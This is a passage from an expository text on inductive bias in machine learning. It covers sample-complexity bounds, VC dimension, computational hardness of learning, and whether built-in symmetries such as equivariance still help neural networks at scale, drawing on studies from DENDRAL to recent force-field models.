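Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and colleagues, in *A General Lower Bound on the Number of Examples Needed for Learning*, proved a limit in the other direction. It uses the VC dimension d of the hypothesis space (named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis), which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the space can label in every possible way. If ε is at most 1/8, δ is at most 1/100 and d is at least 2, every learner needs at least

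(d − 1) / (32ε)

examples. A space that contains every rule can label all 1,048,576 inputs in every way, so d is 1,048,576 and the limit is about 328,000. Unlimited computing power does not help, and neither does permission to return a rule from outside the space.

The proof resembles that of the worst-case no-free-lunch theorem. It uses d inputs that the space can label in every way. One has probability 1 − 8ε, and the other d − 1 share the remaining 8ε equally. In a sample of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, about (d − 1)/4 fall on these rare inputs, so the learner usually misses at least half of them. As in the earlier proof, it mislabels half of the missed inputs on average. Its average error is then at least 8ε × 1/2 × 1/2 = 2ε, twice what the user will accept, and for some target its error must exceed ε with probability greater than δ.

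The constant 32 makes the lower bound looser than necessary. Devroye and Lugosi (1995) improved the coefficient by a factor of 8/3, and a direct calculation for the 20 features gives a still higher bound. If all inputs are equally probable and a coin toss decides each label, the learner mislabels about half of the inputs it has not seen, so it must see about 80% of all inputs to reach an error of 0.1. Random draws often repeat an input, so this takes about 1.7 million examples. The unrestricted learner needs between 1.7 and 7.3 million examples in the worst case, while 266 are enough if the target is known to be a conjunction. That knowledge reduces the number of examples needed by a factor of at least 6,000.

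### When the target is outside the space

All of this assumes that the expert was right. Suppose instead that the target is the exclusive-or of two features, so an input is positive if exactly one of them is yes, and that all inputs are equally likely. The best conjunctions, such as "feature 1 is yes and feature 2 is no", cover one of the two positive cases and miss the other, which makes up a quarter of all inputs. A learner restricted to conjunctions will therefore mislabel at least 25% of new inputs, however many examples it receives.

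*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) divides such an error in the standard way, into approximation error and estimation error. The approximation error is the true error of the best hypothesis in the space, here 25%. The estimation error is the extra error from picking a worse hypothesis, and it shrinks as the sample grows. A learner that cannot assume its space contains the target also needs more examples, because the number required to keep the estimation error below ε grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. By a standard bound from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, about 5,500 examples are enough to come within 10 percentage points of the best conjunction's error with 99% probability. The learner in the exclusive-or problem would then have an error between 25% and 35%, and further examples could not bring it below 25%.

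A larger space usually lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error, so textbooks describe a trade-off between the two. Better knowledge can reduce both. The 1,942 rules that use at most two features include the exclusive-or, and 122 examples are enough to learn it with an error of at most 10%. The conjunctions would need more examples even if they contained the target. But if the target were a conjunction of three features, the two-feature rules would have an approximation error of 12.5%.

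As Sterkenburg and colleagues point out, theorems control only the estimation error, so a low approximation error still depends on knowledge of the domain. With a large enough sample, though, a poor choice of space tends to show up in the training error. The training error of every hypothesis in the space is then probably close to its true error, so the user of the conjunction learner would see that no conjunction fits much more than 75% of the examples. This is a reason to suspect the space, although noisy labels could produce the same number.

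### Infinite spaces and the VC dimension

The bound for finite spaces is useless when there are infinitely many hypotheses, as there are with straight lines that divide a plane into a positive and a negative side, but the VC dimension can still be finite. Three points that are not all on one line can be labeled in eight ways, and for each labeling, some line puts the positive points on one side and the negative ones on the other. No set of four points allows this. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, or on its edge, no line can separate it from the other three. Otherwise the points are the corners of a four-sided figure, and no line can separate one diagonal pair from the other, which for a square is the exclusive-or again. Lines in a plane therefore have a VC dimension of 3.

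In a space with n numerical features, the corresponding flat boundaries have a VC dimension of n + 1, and boxes with sides parallel to the axes have one of 2n, so the rectangles in the papaya example have a VC dimension of 4. The VC dimension closely matches the number of adjustable parameters in these cases, but not in general. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, gives the usual counterexample, the curves sin(αx). They have one adjustable parameter, α, but an infinite VC dimension, because a curve that oscillates fast enough can fit any labeling of suitably placed points.

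The central theorem of the field connects this measure to learning. A hypothesis space is learnable if, for every choice of ε and δ, there is a sample size at which some learner comes within ε of the best hypothesis in the space with probability at least 1 − δ, for every possible distribution of examples. The theorem is that a space is learnable if and only if its VC dimension is finite. In that case, simply choosing the hypothesis with the lowest training error is enough, and the required sample size is proportional to

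(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²,

up to constant factors. For the set of all polynomial boundaries, which has an infinite VC dimension, no sample size works for every distribution.

Finite VC dimension is a weak requirement by itself. The set of all rules on 20 yes-or-no features meets it and so counts as learnable, even though the learner has to see most of the inputs. The guarantees can also overstate how many examples are needed, because they cover every distribution, including ones nobody would expect to meet. Sterkenburg notes that experiments had shown by 1992 that much smaller samples can be enough in practice. For large modern neural networks, the bounds are too loose to guarantee anything.

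### The curse of dimensionality

With many features, the mild assumption that similar inputs usually have the same label is not enough to replace a restricted hypothesis space. Suppose each feature is a number between 0 and 1, and divide its range into ten equal intervals. Two features give a grid of 100 cells, and a few hundred examples will fall in most of them if the inputs are spread evenly. Ten features give 10¹⁰ cells, so a million examples can fall in at most one cell in 10,000, and the learner has no nearby examples for the rest. The mathematician Richard Bellman named this problem the curse of dimensionality.

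Suppose we know that only two particular features out of the ten matter. The grid shrinks to 100 cells again. If the target gives all inputs in a cell the same label, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible rules, and with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 the finite bound is 740 examples, compared with about 69 billion for all ten features. Most of the saving remains even if we don't know which two features matter. There are 45 possible pairs, and allowing for all of them raises the bound to only 778. Knowing that few features matter is therefore more valuable than knowing which ones, because the data can then identify them.

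### Can a general-purpose learner manage with enough data?

Many flexible methods are consistent, meaning that their error approaches the lowest possible on essentially any problem as the number of examples grows without limit and the method becomes more flexible at a suitable rate. Nearest neighbor is consistent if the number of neighbors it averages grows slowly with the sample, and neural networks are consistent if their size does too. Consistency seems to make prior knowledge unnecessary.

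In *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma*, Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat (1992) argued that consistency, meaning convergence to the best possible solution as the number of examples grows without limit, has little practical value for difficult problems because it does not guarantee good results from a sample of any given size. A flexible method has low statistical bias but high variance, and reducing the variance takes either more examples or a stronger inductive bias. For problems such as recognizing any legible handwritten character, in any style, size and lighting, they argued that a large enough training set "exists only in theory".

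The first experiments by Geman and colleagues show that the best degree of flexibility depends on the problem. A sine wave divides a rectangle into an upper and a lower part. They trained each method on 100 separate samples of 100 labeled points to measure its statistical bias and variance. When the wave was a sharp boundary, flexible settings worked best, such as averaging over two or three neighbors or using a neural network with 15 hidden units (the computing elements between input and output). When they made the labels near the boundary random, averaging over eight or nine neighbors or using a network with a single hidden unit worked better.

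They then used 1,200 handwritten digits from 12 people, each a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. To make the task harder, they flipped each pixel with a probability of 20%. They trained each learner on 200 digits and tested it on 600 others. Larger neural networks again had less bias and more variance, though the pattern was less regular than in the first experiments. Even the best network's error corresponds to roughly 40% wrong answers.

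The most informative experiment used the clean digits and changed only the measure of similarity in the nearest-neighbor method. The ordinary measure counts the pixels in which two images differ, so a digit that moves slightly to one side can look very different from the original. The alternative measures how much one image has to be deformed to match the other. A shift adds nothing to this measure, and a slightly different stroke angle adds little. The nearest-neighbor method had done about as well as the best neural network with the ordinary measure, and it made substantially fewer errors with the deformation measure, using the same training examples. The deformation measure builds in something people know about handwriting, which the learner would otherwise have had to work out from examples. Geman and colleagues concluded that in many cases "designing the right biases amounts to solving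 the problem".

They do not claim that every problem needs this treatment. A lender with thousands of past loans and about 20 facts about each applicant can reasonably use a flexible method. They also describe how a decision-tree method, given only 470 examples with 80 variables each, helped General Motors engineers cut the scrap rate of a casting process by more than 75%. With so few examples, the method could not have learned how all 80 variables affect the castings, but the engineers only needed to find one achievable range of settings that usually gave good castings.

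The experiments support the claim that a good bias helps at a fixed sample size. They are weaker evidence that difficult tasks need impractically many examples, since the size of the training sets never varied. That claim rests on the theoretical bounds and the curse of dimensionality. Geman and colleagues considered it infeasible to learn general object recognition in real scenes from examples, but neural networks have since done so. These networks had far more data than anyone had in 1992, and many also had built-in structure, such as convolution, that reduces the number of examples they need.

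### When a larger space is easier to search

A smaller space needs fewer examples, as long as it contains a good hypothesis. However, finding a good hypothesis in the smallest adequate space sometimes takes longer than finding one in a larger space that includes the smaller one.

The classic example is 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formulas, which are rules that join three conjunctions with "or", such as "(a and b) or (c and d) or e". With 20 features there are at most 3⁶⁰ of them, so the finite bound for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01 is 706 examples. But *Computational Limitations on Learning from Examples*, by Pitt and Valiant, proves that unless RP = NP, no algorithm that must return a rule of the same form can learn them in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly check a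 proposed solution, and RP is the class that randomized algorithms can solve in polynomial time with a limited chance of missing a "yes". Most computer scientists believe the two classes differ, but nobody has proved it.

Pitt and Valiant turn a coloring problem into a learning problem. The coloring problem is to decide whether the points of a network can be colored red, green or blue so that no two linked points have the same color. This problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Pitt and Valiant make one feature for each point. For each point, they create a positive example in which its feature is "no" and all others are "yes". For each link, they create a negative example in which the features of its two endpoints are "no" and all others are "yes".

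If a coloring exists, it gives a rule that fits all the examples. The first conjunction requires a "yes" for every point that is not red, the second for every point that is not green, and the third for every point that is not blue. The positive example for a red point satisfies the first conjunction, because its only "no" is at that point, which the first conjunction does not test. A negative example has a "no" at two points of different colors, so it violates all three conjunctions. Conversely, any 3-term rule that fits the examples gives a valid coloring. A fast learner with a small enough ε would have to fit every example, so one could use it to decide whether a network can be colored.

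The way out is to let the learner return rules of another form. By ordinary logic, the rule "(a and b) or (c and d) or e" is equivalent to

(a or c or e) and (a or d or e) and (b or c or e) and (b or d or e).

Every 3-term DNF formula can be rewritten as a set of conditions joined by "and", where each condition offers at most three alternatives. Formulas in this form are called 3-CNF, for "conjunctive normal form", and they can also express many rules that no 3-term DNF formula can. An algorithm by Valiant learns 3-CNF formulas quickly. It starts with every possible condition, deletes each one that some positive example violates, and returns the rest.

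Making the computation feasible requires more examples. With 20 features there are 9,920 possible conditions and therefore up to 2⁹⁹²⁰ formulas, which raises the finite bound from 706 examples to about 69,000. Ehrenfeucht and colleagues note that the best efficient algorithm they knew of used more examples than are necessary in principle, and that this gap grows with the square of the number of features.

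Changing the hypothesis space does not always help. In *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, Kearns and Valiant observe that a result like Pitt and Valiant's leaves open whether another space would make learning efficient, and they show that for some kinds of rules no space does. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that such results need assumptions stronger than RP ≠ NP and similar to those behind cryptography, namely that certain problems are hard on average and not only in the worst case.

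### Measuring bias in bits

The finite bound suggests measuring prior knowledge by how many times it halves the hypothesis space, which is a number of bits. Boopathy, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Exact Computation of Inductive Bias*, apply a similar idea to real tasks. They start with a broad space of hypotheses and a way of drawing random ones that fit the training data, at least approximately. The inductive bias that the task requires is then

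−log₂(probability that a random hypothesis has a test error of at most ε).

If one in 1,024 of the random hypotheses does well enough on the test, the task requires ten bits of bias beyond what the training data provide. Boopathy and colleagues estimated the required bias for four tasks, using two broad hypothesis spaces. One is an infinite-dimensional space of smooth functions, defined by a kernel, which measures how similar two inputs are. The other is a set of nine-layer neural networks trained from different random starting points.

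| Task | Bits required, kernel space | Bits required, neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pendulum | 29 | 1.0 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2,568 | 37.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 2,670 | 327.3 |
| Omniglot (new characters from one example each) | 2,857 | 1,925.6 |

On the first three tasks, a random network that fits the training data is much more likely to generalize than a random function from the kernel space. Boopathy and colleagues infer that choosing neural networks already supplies a lot of useful bias. The advantage is much smaller on Omniglot. They attribute this to the structure of the task, which requires the learner to relate a new image to the examples it was just given, something ordinary networks have no built-in tendency to do.

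The estimates depend on a good deal of extrapolation, because nobody can draw enough random functions to observe an event with a probability of 2 to the power −2,568. Boopathy and colleagues drew a limited number, fitted a standard statistical curve to the functions' test errors, and used the far tail of that curve. An earlier method gave only an upper bound for MNIST, about 10¹⁶ bits, in a space that may have been broader. The number of bits also depends as much on the starting space as on the task, as the table's two columns show. It measures only what a fixed training set leaves undecided, so it cannot be converted into a number of examples saved at seven per bit.

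## How is knowledge of a domain built into a learner, and does it still pay with more data?

The savings calculated so far assume that an expert can give the learner the right hypothesis space, but people's knowledge of a domain rarely comes in that form. For example, people know that a cat on the left of a photograph would still be a cat on the right, but a designer has to turn this fact into a property of the learner. Several methods do this, and they differ in the resources they require and in how strictly they hold the learner to the fact.

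### From a fact to a bias

One way is to choose features that the irrelevant change does not affect. If a program first finds the object and cuts out a centered picture of it, the learner is never given the same cat in two positions. This only moves part of the problem into the program that finds the object. The choice is easier in chemistry. A molecule's energy does not depend on its position or orientation, so a designer can describe the molecule by the distances between its atoms and the angles between its bonds, which stay the same however it moves or turns.

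The designer can also put the fact into the architecture of a neural network. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function. In a fully connected network, every unit in the first layer has a separate weight for every pixel. In a locally connected network, each unit receives only a small patch of the image, a property called locality. But the network learns different weights for each patch, so it has to learn what a cat's ear looks like separately for every place an ear might appear. A convolutional network has locality too, but avoids this repetition through weight sharing, which means using the same weights for every patch.

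Convolution is a special case of a symmetry constraint. A function f is equivariant to a transformation g if

f(g·x) = g·f(x)

for every input x, so that transforming the input transforms the output in the corresponding way. If a photograph shifts ten pixels to the right, the places where a convolutional layer detects an ear also shift ten pixels to the right (apart from effects at the edges). A function is invariant if the output does not change at all, so f(g·x) = f(x). The label "cat" should be invariant to shifts, while a program that reports the cat's position should be equivariant. Many networks are equivariant in every layer except the last, where they add up or average over positions to produce an invariant label. Designers have built similar networks for rotations. When a molecule turns, its energy stays the same and the forces on its atoms turn with it, so the energy is invariant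 and the forces are equivariant.

Data augmentation leaves the network unconstrained and changes the training set instead. The designer adds shifted copies of each photograph with the same label, and the network has to work out from them that position is irrelevant. A related method adds a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimizes:

loss = error on the training examples + λ × (violation of the symmetry).

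For the cat, the violation could be the average difference between the network's outputs for a photograph and for shifted copies of it, and λ sets how much this difference counts in training. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (2025) adds a training objective of this kind to steer an ordinary network toward equivariance to rotations of a molecule.

Building a symmetry into the architecture is a restriction bias, while augmentation and penalties leave the hypothesis space unchanged. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) points out that a network with built-in invariance is exactly invariant for any weights, whereas augmentation only encourages invariance on the kind of data used in training. In the paper's small experiment, a network with built-in symmetry learned from 400 examples to solve a task that an augmented two-layer network could not solve.

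Strictly building a fact into a learner helps only if the fact is true. A digit classifier whose output must stay the same when an image is rotated 180 degrees cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9, however many digits it is trained on.

### What locality and weight sharing are worth

In *Role of Locality and Weight Sharing in Image-Based Tasks*, Lahoti, Karp and colleagues (2024) proved how many examples a learner can save in a simplified image task by using the fact that moving an object doesn't change its label. Each image has k patches of d pixels. One randomly chosen patch contains a fixed pattern, either as it is or with its sign reversed, and random noise covers the whole image. The label is the sign of the pattern, regardless of its position. The learner does not know the pattern.

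The three networks in the comparison each have one hidden layer of k units. The table gives the results for k = 100 and d = 10, which makes an image of 1,000 pixels. It leaves out constants, logarithms and the noise level, so the numbers of examples are only orders of magnitude.

| Network | What it builds in | Weights | Examples it needs at least | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
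| Fully connected | Neither property | k²d = 100,000 | k²d = 100,000 | not given |
| Locally connected | Locality | kd = 1,000 | kd = 1,000 | k(k + d) = 11,000 |
| Convolutional | Locality and weight sharing | d = 10 | not given | k + d = 110 |

A fully connected network has to learn the pattern separately for each of the k positions. Its architecture doesn't specify which pixels belong to the same patch, so for each position it has to estimate a weight for all kd pixels, which takes on the order of kd examples with the pattern in that position. Only about one example in k has it there, so the total is on the order of k²d. A locally connected network also learns each position separately but has only d weights to estimate there, so it needs at least kd examples. In a convolutional network, every example helps to estimate the same d weights, so one would expect it to need about d examples instead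 of k + d. Lahoti and colleagues attribute the extra k to their analysis of gradient descent, the standard training method, and suggest that an efficient algorithm may actually need those examples.

The ratios are more meaningful than the numbers because all the bounds are proportional to the variance of the noise. The proof for fully connected networks also assumes that this variance is at most roughly 1/k. The task is much simpler than learning from photographs, since the pattern always looks the same and always falls within a single patch.

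A lower bound that holds for every learning algorithm, like those in the previous section, could not show that a fully connected network needs more examples than a convolutional one. A fully connected network can imitate a convolutional one by setting the unneeded weights to zero and making the others equal. An algorithm that trained it under these constraints would need as few examples as the convolutional network does, so the proof can cover only some algorithms and has to specify which.

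Lahoti and colleagues cover equivariant algorithms, including ordinary gradient descent from random starting weights. If the pixels of every image are shuffled by the same rule in training and testing, the pictures look like static to a person, but a fully connected network trained by gradient descent does exactly as well on average as before, because it never used which pixels were neighbors. The useful bias therefore belongs to the architecture and the training algorithm together. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020), in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?*, had already used this property to construct a simple task on n input values that a convolutional network can learn from a constant number of examples, while a fully connected one needs on the order of n².

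### Does the advantage last?

With enough examples, all three kinds of network learn the pattern, so built-in knowledge might matter less as datasets grow. But it might also keep helping. If learning consists of narrowing down a set of hypotheses, a learner that starts with a smaller set can use all its data and computation to refine that set. Researchers cannot tell from theory which effect dominates in large networks, so they have turned to experiments.

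*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) studies simulated collisions between rigid objects. The network receives the shapes of three to ten objects and their positions at two moments, and predicts their positions at the next. Turning, shifting or mirroring the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, changes the outcome in the same way. The paper compares a standard transformer, in which every part of the input can exchange information with every other part, with a similar transformer that has this symmetry built in.

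In one set of experiments, Brehmer and colleagues held the amount of computation fixed and varied the number of distinct training examples by a factor of 100,000. The equivariant network outperformed the plain transformer throughout, and by a wider margin when data was scarcer. But when they trained the plain transformer on randomly rotated, shifted and mirrored copies of the examples, it became as data-efficient as the equivariant network. This took thousands of passes through the data. When each example appeared only once, this augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant network still did better.

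The other experiments gave both networks practically unlimited data and varied the computation by a factor of 1,000. The equivariant network's error was about half the plain transformer's at every amount of computation. Both errors followed a power law, falling in proportion to C^(−γ), where C is the computation. The exponent γ was 0.268 for the plain transformer and 0.236 for the equivariant network, a difference small enough to be chance, so there was no clear evidence that the equivariant network's advantage shrank as computation grew.

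With an exponent of 0.268, the plain transformer needs about 13 times as much computation to halve its error. However, Brehmer and colleagues counted arithmetic operations in an idealized way, and two networks with the same count could differ by up to a factor of ten in actual training time. The equivariant network used the hardware less efficiently, so its advantage in training time may be much smaller.

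Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage of built-in knowledge grows with more data. Their networks predict the energy of a molecule and the force on each atom, which otherwise require slow quantum-mechanical calculations. They trained four architectures on up to 34 million molecules, showing each molecule once. All four build in the fact that the order of the atoms and the position of the molecule don't matter, but they treat rotation differently.

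| Network | How it treats rotation | Data exponent | Compute exponent | Fall in error from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic network | No constraint | 0.31 | 0.142 | 28% |
| EGNN | Vectors that turn with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.173 | 33% |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles, which do not change | 0.50 | 0.255 | 44% |
| eSEN | More detailed geometric quantities that turn with the molecule | 0.75 | 0.403 | 60% |

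If these trends continue, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the ratio of the basic network's error to eSEN's by about 1.8. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh conclude that designers should not leave networks to learn fundamental symmetries on their own, especially at large scale. Their conclusion contradicts the common reading of Richard Sutton's "bitter lesson", that general methods with more computation eventually beat built-in knowledge.

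Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tried to teach the basic network the symmetry through a penalty, which measured the error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The network then benefited slightly more from additional data, but its compute exponent did not change. Because it processed six versions of each molecule instead of one, it needed roughly six times as much computation to reach the same error. They tested one simple form of penalty and leave open whether another would do better.

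Augmentation did not close the gap either. When trained on only 1% of the molecules for 100 passes, the basic network eventually overfitted without augmentation. With augmentation, it improved as though it were receiving new molecules, but at the same slow rate as in the main experiment, and eSEN's lead continued to grow.

The setup has several limits. Each network had to fit in the memory of one graphics processor, and the main results come from a single pass through the data, whereas chemists often make many. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out standard transformers because training them was unstable. They also did not test pre-training on distorted structures, which others have used with unconstrained networks.

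### Success with weaker constraints

Some of the best-known systems build in less symmetry than their predecessors. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and can combine information from all of them from the first layer on, while a convolutional network is restricted to nearby pixels. It still applies the same weights to each patch, but has to learn most of the relationships between positions. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, describe ConvNeXt, a modernized convolutional network, as the only architecture so far that rivals vision transformers while staying strictly equivariant to shifts. They write that the usual approach in computer vision is to learn geometric regularities from massive pre-training data.

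AlphaFold 3, which Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024) presented in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins together with the molecules they bind. Its predecessor, AlphaFold 2, had equivariance built into its architecture, but AlphaFold 3 relies on augmentation instead. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) lists several later systems for molecules and materials that made the same choice, and attributes the trend to the finding that augmentation performs about as well on large datasets while being simpler to program and needing less compute. AlphaFold 3 shows that top results are possible without built-in rotational symmetry, but its designers changed much else at the same time, so we can't tell from it what the symmetry would have added.

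*Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) gives a more direct comparison. Their network, PET, predicts energies and forces without any constraint on rotation. On a benchmark for discovering stable materials, it performed about as well as eSEN, the equivariant network that improved fastest in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments. On a large set of drug-like molecules and related systems, PET had lower energy errors than eSEN in all seven test groups and lower force errors in five. PET made three times as many passes through the data during training, but Bigi and colleagues estimate from the two networks' speeds that the total computation was similar.

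PET learns symmetry only approximately. Bigi and colleagues used it to relax about 257,000 crystal structures, which means moving the atoms until the forces on them nearly vanish. 70% of the structures kept their original symmetry under a strict tolerance, and 88% did under a looser one. The remaining errors are rarely serious, and averaging predictions over several orientations reduces them. Dropping conservation of energy caused more problems. Networks that predict forces directly, without deriving them from an energy, often did worse in practical calculations even when their test errors were just as low.

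Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, also removed locality by giving a plain transformer the atoms' coordinates and types without specifying which atoms were close enough to interact. In the early layers, the model's representation of each atom came to depend mainly on nearby atoms, and their influence dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms (ten-billionths of a meter). Chemists had chosen cutoffs in the same range by hand for earlier networks. A billion-parameter version was competitive on some measures with an equivariant network trained on the same data with the same amount of computation.

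Hölzl and colleagues measured how the benefit of building in a symmetry changes with dataset size. They modified ConvNeXt to be equivariant to quarter-turns, then trained the original and modified versions on nine image datasets with between 3,300 and 262,000 training images. The equivariant version was more accurate on all nine, by 10.3 percentage points on average. Its advantage fell by about 9.7 points for each tenfold increase in the number of images, so it would reach zero near 267,000 images. When they first trained both versions on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, the original was more accurate on all nine datasets, by 2.8 points on average.

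The break-even figure is only a rough guide, since the nine datasets differ in subject as well as size. The largest, which consists of microscope images of tissue, is almost at the predicted break-even point but still showed a gain of 1.9 points. The comparison after pre-training is also slightly uneven, because the equivariant version has one-sixth as many parameters, which may have limited what it could learn from ImageNet.

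In these experiments, augmenting the training data with randomly rotated copies made the original ConvNeXt 7.7 points less accurate on average, probably because most test photographs are upright and the network also had to learn orientations it was not tested on. The equivariant version was 5 points less accurate when its last layer discarded orientation to make the output invariant than when it kept this information. Orientation evidently helps to identify objects in ordinary photographs, even though rotating a picture does not change what it shows.

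### Why the results differ

The studies disagree partly because they measure the advantage differently. If built-in symmetry always halves the error, the gain is 20 points when the error falls from 40% to 20%, but only 2 points when it falls from 4% to 2%. The shrinking gain in percentage points that Hölzl and colleagues found is therefore at least partly compatible with the constant ratio that Brehmer and colleagues found. The difference in measurement does not explain why the order reversed after pre-training. The unconstrained network had presumably learned much of what the symmetry would have supplied by training on the photographs in ImageNet.

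The growing advantage in Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's experiments is harder to explain, and symmetry is probably not its only cause, because their four networks also differ in other ways. GemNet-OC uses only distances and angles, yet it improved faster than EGNN, perhaps because it combines information from four atoms at a time. They also found that eSEN improves faster when it uses more detailed geometric quantities. But the simpler version of eSEN already obeys the rotational symmetry exactly, so the faster improvement comes from a richer description of the molecule, not from excluding more hypotheses.

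*Position* (2026), an article on machine learning in quantum chemistry, makes the same distinction about an earlier network called NequIP. NequIP learned the forces in water and ice from 133 atomic configurations and matched a model that had used 133,500. Its competitors were already invariant to rotation, but they used only quantities that ignore direction. NequIP also carried directions through all its layers. When researchers removed this feature and kept the rest of the network the same size, error fell more slowly with more data.

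The quality of the unconstrained network also matters. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh's basic network got worse when they added layers, whereas their equivariant ones improved. PET also has no rotational constraint, but it uses a transformer, has had much more development, and matches or outperforms eSEN. Brehmer and colleagues, who took the most care to compare similar architectures, found no significant difference in the exponents. These results suggest that building in a true symmetry reliably reduces the data needed, and often the computation, but that a poor architecture can hurt performance as much as a missing symmetry.

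The studies also differ in which resources they count. An equivariant network may need fewer operations and still take longer, because graphics processors and their software suit simpler networks better. *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning* (2026), a tutorial, adds that in large companies the scarcest resource is often the time people spend developing and debugging a model. The tutorial also describes some recent work where the usual pattern was reversed, with augmentation giving better accuracy when data were scarce, but networks that first rotate each atom's surroundings to a standard orientation improving faster as data grew.

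Some facts are much easier to learn from examples than others. Bigi and colleagues estimated how many altered copies of a structure a network would need to learn each symmetry of a molecule or crystal by augmentation. They assumed that the energy changes noticeably when an atom moves by about 0.1 ångström.

| Symmetry | Copies needed for each structure |
|---|---|
| Mirror image | 2 |
| Rotation | about 20,000 |
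| Shift within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide | about 1,000,000 |
| Reordering 30 neighboring atoms | 30!, or about 3 × 10³² |

A large dataset can cover twenty thousand orientations, especially because it already contains similar groups of atoms facing in different directions, but no dataset could cover the possible orderings of 30 atoms. PET therefore learns to handle rotation from the data, but its architecture ignores the order of the atoms and their absolute position, and limits each atom's direct interactions to its neighborhood. The plain transformer in Brehmer and colleagues' study also has domain knowledge built in, despite its name. It ignores the order in which it receives the surfaces of the objects, and it moves each object as a rigid whole, because predicting the corners separately had worked much worse.

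## Why is expert knowledge hard to supply by hand?

A molecule's energy stays the same when the molecule turns. Physicists know that this is exactly true, and a programmer can write it as an equation. But most of what experts know is less certain or harder to write down. Baxter says that methods that get their bias from an expert are limited by the accuracy and reliability of the expert's knowledge, and by how much of it the expert can transfer to the learner.

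### Assumptions that are only roughly true

A false assumption can keep a model's error above some minimum. For example, a digit classifier that must ignore 180-degree rotations cannot distinguish 6s from 9s. If all ten digits are equally common, 6s and 9s make up 20% of the images. The classifier gets at least half of these wrong, so its error rate is at least 10%.

An assumption that is nearly true can help or hurt, depending on the amount of data. Suppose an expert tells the learner to ignore a feature that occasionally matters. With m examples, let the error be 2% + 50/m if the learner follows this advice and 500/m if it does not. (The numbers are invented, but a restricted learner typically starts ahead and then levels off.)

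| Training examples | Error with the assumption | Error without it |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.0% | 10.0% |
| 22,500 | 2.2% | 2.2% |
| 100,000 | 2.05% | 0.5% |

An expert who tried the assumption on 5,000 examples would judge it very successful. Someone who later used the same program with 100,000 examples would get four times the achievable error, and might not suspect that the assumption was the cause. A soft bias is safer here because enough data can override it.

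Plausible assumptions can also hurt from the start. In 2005 Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs published a method that used the directions of edges to find pedestrians in photographs. Vision programs often blurred an image slightly before looking for edges, to remove noise and make the exact position of an edge matter less. Dalal and Triggs found that blurring at a scale of two pixels cut the share of pedestrians detected from 89% to 80%, at a rate of one false alarm per 10,000 image windows. Much of the useful information was in fine, sharp edges, which the blurring destroyed.

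### Knowledge that people cannot state

People recognize a friend's face at once but cannot state the rule they use. The philosopher Michael Polanyi called this tacit knowledge and wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". In *Learning Model Bias*, written in 1995, Baxter (2019) points out that people can learn a new face from a single example. On Baxter's theory, this suggests that the brain already has a way of representing faces that leaves very little to learn about each new one. People therefore have an excellent inductive bias for faces, but researchers could not program it because they largely did not know what the representation was.

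Much professional skill is similarly hard to supply by hand. *DENDRAL* (Lindsay, Buchanan and colleagues, 1993) cites evidence that expert chess players differ from novices almost entirely in how many common arrangements of pieces they know. An expert knows an estimated 10,000 to 100,000, about the number of words a fluent speaker recognizes. Players learn these arrangements through long experience, and few could list them for a programmer.

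Expert systems are programs that apply an expert's knowledge to problems in that expert's field. Their builders had to extract this knowledge from experts, work that Feigenbaum (1977) called knowledge engineering in *The Art of Artificial Intelligence*. The difficulty of getting knowledge out of experts and into programs became known as the knowledge-acquisition bottleneck.

Feigenbaum had met the problem in DENDRAL, a project that began at Stanford in 1965. He, Lindsay and other colleagues looked back on it almost three decades later. DENDRAL helped chemists work out the structure of an unknown molecule, mainly from its mass spectrum. A mass spectrometer breaks a sample's molecules into pieces by bombarding them with electrons, then sorts the pieces by mass. The chemist has to guess which structure would break into those pieces. DENDRAL could generate every arrangement of a given set of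 atoms that the rules of chemical bonding allow, and it used further knowledge of chemistry to shorten the list.

Most of that knowledge came from people. When the team showed an early version to Carl Djerassi, a leading authority on mass spectrometry, he "saw how stupid the program was". Alan Duffield, a chemist from Djerassi's laboratory, then worked with Bruce Buchanan almost every day to transfer the knowledge the program lacked. Lindsay and colleagues describe the two men's conversations as time-consuming and error-prone, and estimate that encoding knowledge took thousands of hours in total. The results included about 50 rules for interpreting the spectra of particular chemical families and a list of 20 classes of unstable structures.

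Even simple facts could be awkward to encode. Adding a new kind of atom meant editing only a list and a few of the atom's properties. But valence, the number of bonds an atom can form, affected so many parts of the program that nobody could have separated them from the rest. Extending the program to molecules with rings meant rethinking large sections of the code.

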